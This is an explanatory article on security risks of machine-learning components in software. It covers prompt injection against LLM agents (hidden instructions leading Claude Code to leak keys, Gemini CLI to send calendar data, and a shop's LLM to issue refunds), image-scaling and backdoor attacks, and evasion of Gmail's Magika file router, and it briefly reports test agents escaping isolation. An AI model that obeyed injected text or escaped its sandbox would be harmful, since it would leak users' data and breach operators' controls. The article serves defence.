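# Security risks of embedding machine-learning models in conventional software

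## What changes when a learned model becomes part of a program

Conventional software follows rules that programmers wrote. Many programs now also contain a learned model, a component whose behaviour comes from fitting data. A mail server filters spam with a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories; a database uses a small fitted function to predict where a record lies on disk; a help desk drafts its replies with a language model. Each of these models runs inside an ordinary program with login checks, permission tables and scanners. The people who designed those protections made assumptions about where data comes from and which component may act on it. A model can make those assumptions false even though the older code still works as before.

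NCC Group, a security consultancy that has run test attacks on dozens of AI applications, attributes the most damaging flaws to this mismatch between AI systems and conventional components. The firm gives no counts and sells such tests, so its view is a practitioner's judgement, but it is consistent with research that treats security as a property of the whole system.

That line of work began with shared computers. Jerome Saltzer listed five design principles in a 1974 article on Multics, an early multi-user system, according to *Security Design Principles* (2012). A year later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder expanded the list to eight and added two more that applied only imperfectly to computers. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, applied all ten to learned models and pointed out that models and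 the systems around them depend on each other. A model is only as secure as the machine that hosts it, and a network whose controller relies on a learned intrusion detector may go down if the detector errs. At the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020), in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, divided a generic learning system into nine components, from raw data to outputs, and identified 78 risks. They also discussed risks that emerge only between components or when a model's output feeds a larger process. McGraw later presented a similar analysis of large language models, with 81 risks.

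### The security terms

Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into three kinds: reading information without authority, changing it without authority, and keeping rightful users from it. The Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* calls the corresponding goals by their current names, confidentiality, integrity and availability. Integrity means that data and decisions change only in authorised and correct ways. A shopper who lowers the stored price of a kettle violates integrity, even if the shopper can't read anything else in the database. A forged approval also violates it, even if every stored number stays accurate.

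A security control, such as a password check or a malware scanner, is a mechanism that prevents, detects or limits a violation. Many controls sit at trust boundaries, where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust, such as a customer's browser and a shop's server.

The trusted computing base is all the components whose failure can break the system's security policy. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*, includes hardware and firmware as well as software. On a laptop, the base includes the core of the operating system but not a properly isolated calculator app. Designers try to keep it small because, as Saltzer and Schroeder explained, normal users do not try improper ways in, so mistakes in protection code go unnoticed until somebody inspects it line by line, which is feasible only if the code is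 small and simple.

Least privilege means that every program and user has only the permissions the job requires. A program that prints shipping labels has to read addresses but does not need permission to change prices. The rule limits the damage from an error and leaves an auditor fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a permission.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. A bank's server that follows this principle verifies who owns the account at each transfer, not just at login. The reference monitor, a small, tamper-proof mechanism, does the checking by comparing each request with the policy. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the principle also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. A learned model makes this difficult because a single output may derive from text that several people supplied.

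### What sets a learned component apart

Developers fit a model to examples when they cannot write down a rule for the task, such as deciding whether a picture shows violence. Ordinary programs seldom have complete specifications either, but programmers can usually say which rule a wrong output breaks. A refund function, for example, should pay back no more than the customer paid, once, to the card that paid. In 2018 Papernot could state the integrity requirement for learned models only informally, as solving the task on all valid inputs and doing nothing else. Nobody knew how to make that precise. Privacy was further along, because designers can prove that an algorithm satisfies differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change what the algorithm produces.

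A program that contains a learned model is harder to test. Testers of conventional code often measure what share of its lines their tests execute. A single input to a neural network will probably execute every line, since most of the computation is matrix arithmetic, but the tester learns very little about how the network handles other inputs. A typical classifier also cannot decline to answer. In Papernot's example, an insurer's model sorts applicants into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. Given the records of a patient whose only condition is short-sightedness, the model must still output one of the three, although nothing in its training covered the case.

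Errors of this kind would be tolerable if they struck at random. An attacker, however, can look for them. Write *f* for the model, *x* for an ordinary input and *o* for the output the attacker wants. The attacker then searches for a change δ, small enough that a person would hardly notice it, for which

*f*(*x* + δ) = *o*.

*Security and Privacy* describes how an attacker's search for an adversarial input depends on access to the model. An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute the direction in which a change to the input moves the output fastest, and change the input that way. One who sees only the model's confidence scores can try small changes and keep those that help. Keeping the model secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can query it, train a substitute on its outputs and search for adversarial inputs on the substitute. Papernot notes that inputs which fool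 the substitute are likely to fool the original too, since different models share many of their errors.

A good average score means less in security than elsewhere. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, imagine a reference monitor built from a model that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attackers should do better, because they learn from each refusal and can reuse whatever worked.

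Spammers have long misspelt telltale words to get past filters, but according to *Security and Privacy*, nearly all the sophisticated attacks on classifiers came from academics who wanted to show that an attack was feasible.

A learned model also depends on data that other people may supply, both in training and in use. McGraw and colleagues consider data the most important part of securing a learning system, and observe that an attacker who reaches the training data early enough does not need to attack the finished product. *Security and Privacy* describes an anti-virus company that collected virus samples through a web portal and alleged in 2015 that a competitor had uploaded harmless files as viruses to make its product raise false alarms. Such an attack would not have required breaking into the company's servers, because the portal was designed to accept outside files and those files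 influenced what the product detected.

Repair works differently as well. When a conventional check has a bug, a programmer finds the faulty line, changes it and adds a test. A learned model has no such line, so its developers collect inputs that fool it, add them to the training data with the correct answers, and train again. The new model will probably handle those inputs and others like them, but no one can list beforehand which of its other answers will change. According to the textbook, no method of this sort is likely to remove every exploitable error. A firm that rents its model from a provider usually cannot change the model's training, but it can change the text it sends or the program around the model.

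### Language models, tool calls and prompt injection

A large language model (LLM) is a learned model that takes text, and often images, and produces text, including code and commands. It works by continuing a passage plausibly, and its ability to follow instructions emerged from that. An LLM by itself can only produce output, so developers let it act through tool calls, which are structured requests for the surrounding program to run a function. As NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* describes, the LLM usually outputs a short piece of structured text that names a function and its arguments, and ordinary code reads that text and runs the function. An agent is a program that repeats this cycle until it has finished a task.

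Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that an LLM follows as if it were an instruction from its operator or user. It works because the operator's instructions, the user's request and any document under discussion all reach the model in one stream. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a form became part of a database command, and engineers fixed it by sending the command and the data separately. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the two differ because LLMs have no underlying distinction between data and instructions, although developers can label some text as data and train models to give it less weight. The agency therefore prefers to call an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". Its researchers warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be completely fixed,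 as Computer Weekly reported in *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) examines eleven attacks on commercial agents and identifies the classic security principles each one violated. In one attack, an instruction hidden in a code file led Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out inside a network look-up. The tool required human approval for many commands that could contact unknown servers, but its developers had mistakenly exempted the one that made the look-up. The paper finds a failure of least privilege in six of the eleven cases and an improper flow of information in all of them. These cases show that principles written for time-sharing computers still describe how agents fail, but they were chosen to support an argument and cannot establish how common such failures are.

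### Asset, control and threat actor

*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), an analysis for NCC Group, describes three roles a model can have in a threat model, which is an account of what a system must protect, against whom and by what means. A model is an asset when its parameters, training data, instructions or processors are worth stealing or corrupting. It is a control when something else relies on it for protection, as a mail system relies on a learned malware filter. It is a threat actor when the designer plans for it as they would for a hostile user.

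One model can play all three roles at once. An image-sharing site's moderation classifier is valuable to the site and protects it against violent pictures. If the classifier's output can also trigger account deletions, an attacker who can manipulate that output can delete accounts.

The first two roles call for familiar work, such as restricting access to the files and improving accuracy. The third affects what the designer connects the model to. Anyone who can submit data to a model, directly or through a document it processes, can influence its output, and developers cannot bound that output in advance. An outsider may therefore be able to request any action the model can request. From this, nccdavid concludes that a model should not have access to anything a threat actor would not be given, and that instructing the model to act safely cannot replace this restriction.

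The label does not imply malice or mean that the model must be removed. nccdavid gives the example of a factory where a model shuts down production when it detects a danger to life. A faulty or manipulated model might fail to do so. The factory can keep the model and add fixed checks that stop the machines under conditions already known to be dangerous, whatever the model's output.

A model can also cause harm without an outside attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident in which agents under internal evaluation at OpenAI, with some of their safeguards reduced, got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. A design that limits what a model can reach does not depend on knowing why the model misbehaves.

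Researchers differ on whether the model belongs to the trusted computing base. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts it outside. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, puts the model's weights and standing instructions inside, yet also treats the LLM as an untrusted generator of code. Both positions make sense, because the weights need protection from tampering that can undermine the whole system, but the output of intact weights still needs checking. A malware classifier that works alone is a harder case. The security policy depends on its answers, so it belongs to the trusted base whatever its designers intended. Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that anyone can build provable defences on such a probabilistic foundation.

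Treating the model as a threat actor limits what a product can do. The safest arrangement gives the model a user's text, returns an answer and connects it to nothing else, and nccdavid concedes that such a product is of limited use. Designers also cannot simply forbid an LLM to follow instructions it encounters during a task. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation is such an instruction, and the agent needs it to use the tool. Better-behaved models do reduce the burden on the other defences. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges this but argues that security should not rest on good behaviour alone.

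### One ticket in a shop's support service

An online shop's support service might consist of a public ticket form, an order database, a refund function and a web page where staff read tickets. A customer writes that the kettle in order 1043 arrived cracked. The program never treats the message as instructions. The server limits its length and stores it as data, and the staff page displays it as plain text. An employee reads it, looks up the order through a fixed query, judges the complaint genuine and presses the refund button. The refund function checks that this employee may issue refunds and that the amount does not exceed the price paid.

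The shop then adds an LLM to save time. Program code combines the shop's standing instructions with the ticket and passes both to the LLM, which outputs a tool call to look up order 1043. The code runs the query and adds the order record to the LLM's input. The LLM then outputs a second tool call, for a refund, and a summary for the staff page. The customer gets the same refund as before, only faster, but the data crossing the trust boundaries has changed.

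| Trust boundary | Before the LLM | After the LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Public form to server | Text from anyone | Text from anyone |
| Stored ticket to LLM | Does not exist | A stranger's text joins the shop's instructions |
| Support service to order database | An employee picks the order | LLM output picks the order |
| Support service to refund function | An employee's click, under that employee's permissions | A tool call, under the service's own permissions |
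| Support service to staff page | The customer's text | Text from the LLM, partly derived from the customer's |

Now someone else submits a ticket with a plausible complaint, followed by a sentence asking the LLM to refund an order the sender never placed. The form correctly accepts it, since a complaint can contain any text. If the LLM follows the sentence, the support service sends the refund function a well-formed request. The function confirms that the service may issue refunds and that the amount is within the price paid, then pays. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. None of the old code has malfunctioned, but the refund check had always relied on a person with the right to grant refunds reading the ticket and deciding.

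*SoK* identifies the two places that need new defences: where outside content enters the model's input, and where the model's output reaches something that executes it. In the shop, these are the second row of the table and the three rows below it. The shop must decide what may pass through each one and write ordinary code to enforce that decision, because drawing a box around the LLM in a diagram does not defend either place. McGraw and colleagues warn that the logical divisions of a machine-learning pipeline often make poor trust boundaries, and that engineers have to create real ones separately.

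NCC Group's rule for that decision is to trust a model only as much as the author of the least trusted text it has received. The LLM in the shop receives the shop's instructions, an order record and a message from a stranger. The refund function therefore has to check the LLM's refund requests as if the stranger had typed them into the public form.

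## Input preparation: when the model and the other checks see different data

Customers who report a cracked kettle often attach a photograph, which the shop's LLM may be able to process. Code in the support service first decodes the file into a grid of pixels and shrinks the grid to a size the model accepts, so the LLM doesn't receive the same data the customer sent. Other programs crop pictures, pick a few frames from a video, resample a recording or extract the text from a PDF. An employee who opens the original file, or a scanner that inspects it, may therefore approve one set of data while the model acts on another.

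The difference between the original and prepared data is usually harmless, because a smaller photograph of a kettle still shows a kettle. But an attacker can build a file whose content changes during preparation. This attack does not require a bug in the decoder, such as a memory flaw, and can work even when every component behaves as documented.

### How a picture changes when software shrinks it

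Many image classifiers accept pictures of only one size. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, found image-resizing code in the sample programs of all the major machine-learning frameworks they examined. Even systems with their own cameras may need to resize images. NVIDIA's sample self-driving models took images of 200 by 66 pixels, while the recommended camera mostly produced 1,928 by 1,208. The paper's best-known picture showed sheep, but when a sample program for the Caffe framework shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels, it showed a wolf. The model correctly classified the smaller picture as a white wolf.

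Write *x* for the innocent picture, *t* for the small picture that the attacker wants the model to receive, and *d* for a change to *x*. The attacker looks for the smallest *d* for which

scale(*x* + *d*) ≈ *t*.

*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact formulation of the attack. The attacker minimises the sum of the squared pixel changes under two constraints. Each pixel of the shrunken picture must stay within a small tolerance of the target *t*, and each pixel of the large picture must stay in the permitted range, such as 0 to 255.

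An attacker can alter a large image so that it shows something different when scaled down, because many scaling algorithms ignore most of the pixels. For example, when software reduces an image from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 256 by 256 by the nearest-neighbour method, it copies one pixel from each block of four by four. It therefore reads only 65,536 of the 1,048,576 pixels, or one in sixteen. An attacker can write the target image into those pixels and leave the rest unchanged. A person looking at the large image still sees the original scene, perhaps with some faint noise.

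Other algorithms compute each output pixel as a weighted average over a window of input pixels. For square images, if the window is σ pixels wide and the software shrinks each side by a factor of β, at most σ²/β² of the input pixels affect the result. The window is commonly two pixels wide for bilinear scaling and four for bicubic. When β is four, bilinear scaling uses up to a quarter of the pixels and bicubic scaling can use them all. But the attacker can often choose the size of the upload. If a picture 2,048 pixels wide is shrunk to 256, β is eight and bicubic scaling uses at most a quarter of the pixels. Xiao and colleagues had suggested bicubic scaling as a more robust option, but its fixed window protects only when the reduction is modest.

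The attacker needs no knowledge of the model *f* because, unlike the condition for an ordinary adversarial input, the condition for a scaling attack contains only the scaling function. That function is usually public code that computes fixed weighted sums, so standard optimisation software can solve the problem. The attacker does have to know the scaling algorithm and the output size. Libraries offer only a few algorithms, well-known models have published input sizes, and an attacker can work out both by sending test images to the service. Training the model to resist adversarial inputs does not help, because the scaled image the model receives can be an ordinary photograph of something else.

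Quiring and colleagues tested the attack on 600 pairs of photographs, shrinking images by factors of two to ten. After scaling, the standard image classifier VGG19 recognised the target in nearly every case. Hiding the target from people was harder. The team showed attack images to 36 participants and asked what they could see. Most attacks on the OpenCV and TensorFlow libraries went unnoticed once the scaling factor exceeded five, but participants always spotted the target in attacks on Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods.

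An image file can also show different pictures to programs that scale it to different sizes. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (Lohn, 2020) presents an image that shows a sloth at full size, a shark at 299 by 299 pixels and a boat at 224 by 224. Two common classifiers use these smaller sizes. Adding a second classifier with a different input size may therefore expose a simple attack, but not one designed for both sizes.

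Image scaling can also hide tampering from people who inspect training data. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small mark to some training images and labels them all as one class, so that the trained model assigns that class to any image with the mark. An auditor might notice the mark, so Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, hid a black square that appeared only after scaling. On a small standard image dataset, the backdoor worked almost every time once they had altered 5% of the training images, and hiding the square did not lower the success rate. The two detectors then available missed the hidden square because it changed too little of each image.

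### Vulnerable defaults, then and now

Developers often use a library's default scaling algorithm. In 2017, Xiao and colleagues found that every default they examined in Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch was vulnerable. In 2020, Quiring and colleagues read the source code of OpenCV, Pillow and TensorFlow. They found that OpenCV and TensorFlow used fixed windows for all their common methods except area averaging, which takes the plain average of every pixel in a block. Pillow widened its window as the reduction grew, except in its default method, nearest-neighbour.

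Some of these defaults have since changed. Pillow switched its default from nearest-neighbour to bicubic scaling in January 2020, according to its release notes, *7.0.0 (2020-01-02)* (2020). PyTorch's resizing function later began applying antialiasing, a form of smoothing, by default to every image format it accepts, according to its documentation. OpenCV's *Geometric Image Transformations* still lists bilinear scaling as the default, though the same page says that area averaging generally looks best for shrinking. TensorFlow's 2024 documentation also lists bilinear scaling as the default, with antialiasing off, and R Documentation's *op_image_resize* gives the same default for the R version of Keras, an interface for building neural networks.

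| Library | Default in the 2017 and 2020 studies | Default in later documentation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | Bilinear, fixed window | The same |
| TensorFlow | Bilinear, fixed window | The same, with antialiasing off |
| Pillow, called directly | Nearest-neighbour | Bicubic with a widening window; nearest-neighbour for palette and one-bit images |
| PyTorch's image tools | Bilinear through Pillow, with a widening window | Antialiasing on, also for images stored as numerical arrays |

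A program can thus lose its protection through a change that nobody regards as a security decision. Lohn mentions an alternative version of PyTorch's image tools that replaces Pillow with OpenCV for speed. A team that switched would keep the same model and probably the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but would become vulnerable to scaling attacks.

### Detecting altered pictures

A defender who cannot change the scaling code, or who wants to know about attacks, can try to detect altered images. Scaling algorithms read pixels at regular intervals, so the attacker's changes form a regular grid. A Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, shows the grid as bright peaks at positions the defender can calculate. Another method shrinks the image, enlarges the result and compares it with the original.

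Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, compared old and new detectors on seven combinations of library and algorithm. For each combination, they used half of 585 attack images and half of 585 ordinary photographs to calibrate the detectors to a false-alarm rate of 1%, then tested on the rest. When the attack replaced the whole picture, the best old and new detectors classified 99 to 100% of the test images correctly. An earlier method that counted peaks did no better than guessing, because ordinary objects such as a car's radiator grille also produce peaks.

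Detection was less accurate when the attacker altered only a small area, as in a backdoor attack. These cases matter most to someone auditing training data. The best wave-based detector was right about 90% of the time and the best pixel comparison about 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. For a multicoloured mark, the wave-based detector's accuracy dropped to 79%.

The wave-based detectors also failed against an attacker who knew about them. The researchers added decoy peaks, which cut the best detector's accuracy on fully replaced pictures from 100% to 62%. The images lost some brightness and contrast, but 99% of the attacks still produced the intended label. Comparing pixels after enlargement should be harder to evade, because enlargement uses every pixel and cannot hide the new content. The researchers inferred this from the libraries' code and did not test it with a dedicated attack.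 They recommend running both kinds of detector alongside a safer scaling method.

False alarms could also limit the use of these detectors. The best one raised none, but the test included only about 290 ordinary photographs, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate near 1%. At that rate, a site that receives a million ordinary photographs a day would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them.

### Pictures that carry instructions to language models

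A classifier given the wrong image returns the wrong label, whereas an LLM may read instructions in the image and act on them. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, demonstrated this on several commercial products. In the main example, a user gives a harmless-looking image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. When the software shrinks the image, a prompt injection becomes legible. The assistant then sends data from the user's calendar to the attacker through Zapier, a service that connects applications. The default settings for the Zapier connection approved every tool call without asking the user, and the assistant offered no preview of the shrunken image.

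The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface and programming interface, on Google Assistant on an Android phone, on the assistant Genspark, and on Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers. Vertex AI Studio did display an image, but it was the full-size one, not the shrunken one. To find out how each product shrank images, the team sent test patterns such as checkerboards and slanted edges and studied the distortions. The firm published no success rates, so its work shows that the attack can work on real products but not how reliable it is.

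Scaling is one of several conversions that can cause the model and the other checks to receive different data. The abstract of *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk on the same attack, also lists audio processing and dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

### Text that only the model reads

Programs also prepare text before passing it to a model. In the talk *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring (2023) lists common steps such as converting letters to lower case, reducing words to their stems and deleting very frequent words, and warns that any preparation gives attackers something new to exploit. Some lists of frequent words include "not", so a program that uses such a list may reduce the ticket "do not cancel my order" to "cancel order" before the classifier receives it, while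 the employee reads the full sentence.

Documents offer more ways to deceive, because a PDF or web page contains both text and instructions for displaying it. A person sees the displayed page, but a simple text extractor collects the stored characters and may ignore their colour, size and position. The model can therefore receive text that a person cannot see, such as white letters on a white background, a line beyond the edge of the page or a paragraph behind a picture. Web pages also contain comments and image descriptions that browsers do not normally show, and spreadsheets can have hidden rows. A PDF can also store one letter and display the shape of another, so that the extracted words differ from the displayed ones.

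In the shop, a customer might attach a PDF receipt for the kettle. The malware scanner finds no harmful code in it, and an employee who opens it sees a normal receipt. But the extractor also finds a request in white letters for a refund on a different order, and the support service passes it to the LLM with the rest of the text.

The model can also receive content that the other checks miss. A filter that searches extracted text for suspicious instructions will miss words that exist only as pixels in a scanned page, but a model that accepts images can read them. Length limits have a similar effect. If the filter checks only the first ten pages and the model receives fifty, an attacker can put instructions on page eleven. A file-type classifier that reads only part of a file similarly leaves the rest unexamined.

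Deleting all invisible text would also remove text that people need. Software that makes scanned documents searchable usually places an invisible layer of recognised text over the picture of each page, and blind users depend on hidden image descriptions. A safer program might compare the hidden text with the visible page and set aside documents in which the two don't match.

### Why two parsers disagree

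Language-theoretic security (LangSec) research traces many software flaws to the way programs read input. It treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language, a set of strings defined by exact rules, and the code that reads them as a parser for that language. When two components parse the same bytes by different rules, one may approve an interpretation of the input that the other never uses. LangSec researchers call this mismatch a parser differential.

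Some web browsers once had such a flaw in how they read certificates, the files that prove a website's identity. The authority that issued a certificate read the whole name in the application, saw that it ended in a domain the applicant owned, and signed the certificate. The browser's code treated a special character in the middle of the name as the end of the text, so it read only the first part, which was the name of a bank. The applicant could then impersonate the bank.

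Extracting text from a document fits this description closely. Image scaling fits it more loosely, because the person's viewer and the model's software may decode the file identically and differ only in which pixels they then use. In both cases, checking one interpretation gives little assurance about the other.

LangSec recommends that developers define the accepted input exactly, keep the definition simple and reject anything that does not match before other code acts on it. One reason for keeping it simple is that an algorithm can decide whether two definitions accept the same inputs if the formats are simple enough, such as those that a regular expression can describe. For context-free grammars, which can also describe nested structures, no algorithm can decide this in every case. Developers of complicated formats therefore have to rely on testing, which can find disagreements between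 definitions but cannot rule them out.

This advice works well for an input's format. The shop could accept one image format and one simple document format, and refuse files with hidden layers or unexplained extra data. It does not work for the meaning of a sentence, because no grammar separates a complaint from an instruction to an LLM. Strict parsing can ensure that the employee and the LLM receive the same words, but the LLM may still follow an instruction that is visible to the employee.

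### Making the copies agree

Smoothing before reduction removes the weakness that scaling attacks exploit. With area averaging, all sixteen pixels in each block of the earlier example count equally. Changing one pixel from black to white moves the average by only about 16 of 255 brightness levels, so the attacker has to alter many pixels and the target starts to show in the large picture. In 2020 Quiring and colleagues designed two attacks specifically against area averaging. Both got the target to the model, but parts of it were visible in every large picture, even when the attacker had chosen an innocent picture that resembled the target.

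Lohn tested smoothing (antialiasing) on 1,000 photographs, each with another hidden inside. Under TensorFlow's default settings, a standard classifier named the hidden picture 87% of the time, which matched its normal accuracy. With antialiasing on, it named the hidden picture only 0.3% of the time. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 86.9% to 85.0%, probably because smoothing blurs the image. Smoothing can also be much slower for large pictures, although Quiring and colleagues found that area averaging still took far less time than running VGG19.

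They also built a filter for programs that have to keep a vulnerable algorithm. It replaces each pixel that the algorithm will read with the median of its neighbours, and it restored the original label for at least 99.6% of attack images. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2021) later described an attack that uses the scaling step to hide the small disturbance of an ordinary adversarial input instead of a whole picture. The attacker finds this disturbance by repeatedly querying the model. Against four of the five defences tested, including the median filter, the attack still fooled the model with less visible change than an attack on the model alone would need. The filter still blocks the original attack, but it does not make the combination of model and scaling code safe.

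Trail of Bits advises against relying on a less vulnerable scaling algorithm at all, and prefers limiting the size of uploads to shrinking them. Its reported attacks targeted nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling, so they do not refute the results for area averaging. Its caution still makes sense for LLMs, because a hidden instruction only has to be legible and can sit in a dark corner of the image that few users would examine. Limiting uploads works when the model accepts large images. If the model requires a small fixed size, smoothing is probably the better choice.

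A shared decoder addresses more of these disagreements. The program decodes each file once, extracts its text or resizes its pixels once, and gives the same result to the model and to every check meant to protect it. Filters should run after the final resizing, because otherwise they have not checked what the model receives. If an outside provider hosts the model, its servers may resize the image again, so the application should send images that already meet the provider's limits.

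Some checks still need the original file. A malware scanner has to read the file that employees will download. A moderation classifier may judge a picture at 224 by 224 pixels while the site's visitors see the large version, and Lohn points out that an attacker could hide forbidden content from the classifier while leaving it visible to people. Publishing only thumbnails would be impractical, so the site needs a scaling method that keeps the two versions alike. A mistake in a shared decoder also affects every check that relies on it.

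The last remedy is to show reviewers exactly what the model receives. Trail of Bits recommends such a preview even for command-line and programming tools. A user who looked at one would have seen the hidden text in the Gemini example, and an auditor of training data can likewise inspect images after scaling. For documents, the preview would show the extracted text and clearly mark any passage that is not visible on the displayed page.

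A preview helps only if someone looks at it carefully. The 36 participants in the 2020 experiment knew they had to name what they saw, whereas an employee with two hundred tickets to clear will only glance at each thumbnail. When an agent processes attachments overnight, nobody reviews them. Trail of Bits therefore recommends requiring the user's explicit confirmation before any text in an image can trigger a sensitive tool call.

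## Models that decide which security checks apply

Even when a program gives its model and its scanners identical data, it can lose protection if the model's output determines which scanner runs. Thorough malware scanning is slow, so a large mail service cannot run every scanner on every attachment. Instead, it sorts files by type and sends each one to a scanner built for that type. Designers may not think of this sorting step as a security control, since it does not judge whether a file is harmful. But if it sends a malicious file to the wrong scanner, that scanner was not designed to detect the file.

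*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examines this weakness in Gmail. The researchers worked at Google and had Gmail's permission, so they could attack the production service and then help repair it.

### Gmail's three stages

Gmail's malware detection began with a fast scan for signatures, which are telltale features of known malware. An attacker can usually pass this stage with a file that no earlier campaign has used. If the scan found nothing, a second stage identified the file's type and sent the file to one or more specialised scanners, which searched for malware found in that type of file, such as harmful code in PDF documents.

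Older tools identify a file's type by looking for fixed patterns, usually near its beginning. Google supplemented them with Magika, an open-source neural network. The version in the study reads the first, middle and last 512 bytes of a file and computes a probability for each of 113 file types. Google reported that Magika improved file-type identification by 12% on a standard accuracy measure and allowed specialised AI scanners to examine 11% more files. The model therefore strengthened Gmail's defences against ordinary malware.

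Magika's developers never claimed that it could withstand deliberate attack, and they invited outsiders to look for adversarial inputs. Gmail ran it alongside the older tools but relied on it for the file types it recognised better than they did. For those types, Magika had become part of the trusted computing base, although its only output was the name of a file format.

An attacker emailing a malicious PDF would normally have to disguise it from a scanner that specialises in malicious PDFs, which takes skill and a lot of work. The attacker can avoid this by fooling Magika into labelling the PDF as a Windows program. Gmail then sends the file to a scanner for harmful Windows programs, which is unlikely to recognise a harmful document.

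### How a few bytes changed the route

When the study began, Gmail's copy of Magika had the same parameters as the public one, so the researchers could compute on their own machines which bytes of a file influenced the model most. They adapted an existing search method for attacking language models. The adapted method finds the most influential bytes, tries different values for them, keeps the change that most increases the model's error, and repeats.

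The test set contained 1,130 files, ten of each type. In a first experiment, which did not require the altered files to still open, changing five bytes made Magika misclassify 90% of them. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, even one of several megabytes, so five bytes are about 0.3% of its input. Changes in other adversarial attacks are of similar size.

Malware that no longer opens is useless to an attacker, so the team repeated the attack on seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP, two Microsoft Office formats and JavaScript, and changed only bytes that the format allows to vary, such as comments in a PDF. Magika misclassified 90% of the files when the attack could change at most 13 bytes, and all of them when there was no limit. Office files needed the most changes. These figures measure how often Magika misclassified files, not how often malware got through Gmail. The team confirmed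 that the malware still worked in the files used in its demonstration, but did not confirm this across all formats.

### The cost of a wrong route

Let *r* be the probability that the router sends a malicious file to the right scanner. Let *d* be the probability that the right scanner detects it, and *w* the probability that a wrong scanner does. The probability that the whole system detects the file is

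*P* = *r* × *d* + (1 − *r*) × *w*.

With the invented but plausible values *r* = 0.99, *d* = 0.95 and *w* = 0.05, the system catches 94% of malicious files. If an attacker lowers *r* to 0.10 and both scanners work as before, the system catches 14%.

The formula also helps a defender decide what to improve. With *r* at 0.10, raising the right scanner's detection rate from 95% to 99% lifts the total only from 14% to 14.4%, because so few malicious files reach that scanner. If the defender instead adds a general scanner that examines every file, and this raises *w* from 0.05 to 0.50, the total rises to about 55%. The formula assumes that each file goes to a single specialised scanner. Gmail can use more than one, which should make *w* higher than in this example.

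A router's average accuracy is a poor guide to *r* during an attack, because developers measure accuracy on ordinary files and attackers choose theirs. In the study, a model with Magika's design classified 99% of unaltered files correctly, but changing a handful of bytes was enough to defeat such a model. Monitoring average accuracy in production would not help much either. Suppose one attachment in 10,000 is built to mislead the router, and the router misclassifies all of these. Its accuracy over all mail falls only from 99% to 98.99%, while *r* for the attacker's files is zero. A defender has to estimate *r* on files built to fool the router, and repeat the test as attackers adapt.

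### One malicious PDF through Gmail

To find out whether misrouting could get malware past the entire system, Nasr and colleagues emailed a malicious PDF to a second account they owned. Gmail blocked attachments named as Windows programs at upload. It also appeared to send any file whose name ended in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner, regardless of Magika's output, so the team removed the extension. To get past the signature stage, they chose a PDF that popular antivirus products did not detect. They also altered the file to mislead both Magika and the older file-type tools.

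Gmail delivered the message. On Ubuntu 22, the attachment still opened in the PDF viewer because Ubuntu and Gmail identify file types by different rules. This is a parser differential, like those that arise in input preparation. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to restore the missing extension, and some people would hesitate to open such a file.

The demonstration proves that the complete attack was possible, but it used a single file, so it does not show how often the attack would work. A plain rule about file names protected Gmail from the simplest version of the attack, and the researchers had to get around that rule before they could exploit Magika's weakness.

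### A secret key in front of the model

Gmail's first option was to stop using the public model. The researchers tested several private versions against an attacker who has Magika's code and similar training data but not the private model. This attacker trains several substitute models and looks for a file that they all misclassify.

| Change to the private model | What happened in the tests |
|---|---|
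| Retraining from different random starting values | With ten changed bytes, success fell from 90% to 35%; training more substitutes recovered most of the loss |
| Reading bytes from secret positions in the file | Attackers who trained enough substitutes with varied positions succeeded more than 90% of the time |
| Training on adversarial inputs | Larger changes than those used in training still worked; accuracy on ordinary files fell to 97%, then below 90%, as the training allowed for larger changes |
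| Training the public model to respond to different changes than the private one | Worked until the attacker trained several substitutes in the same way |

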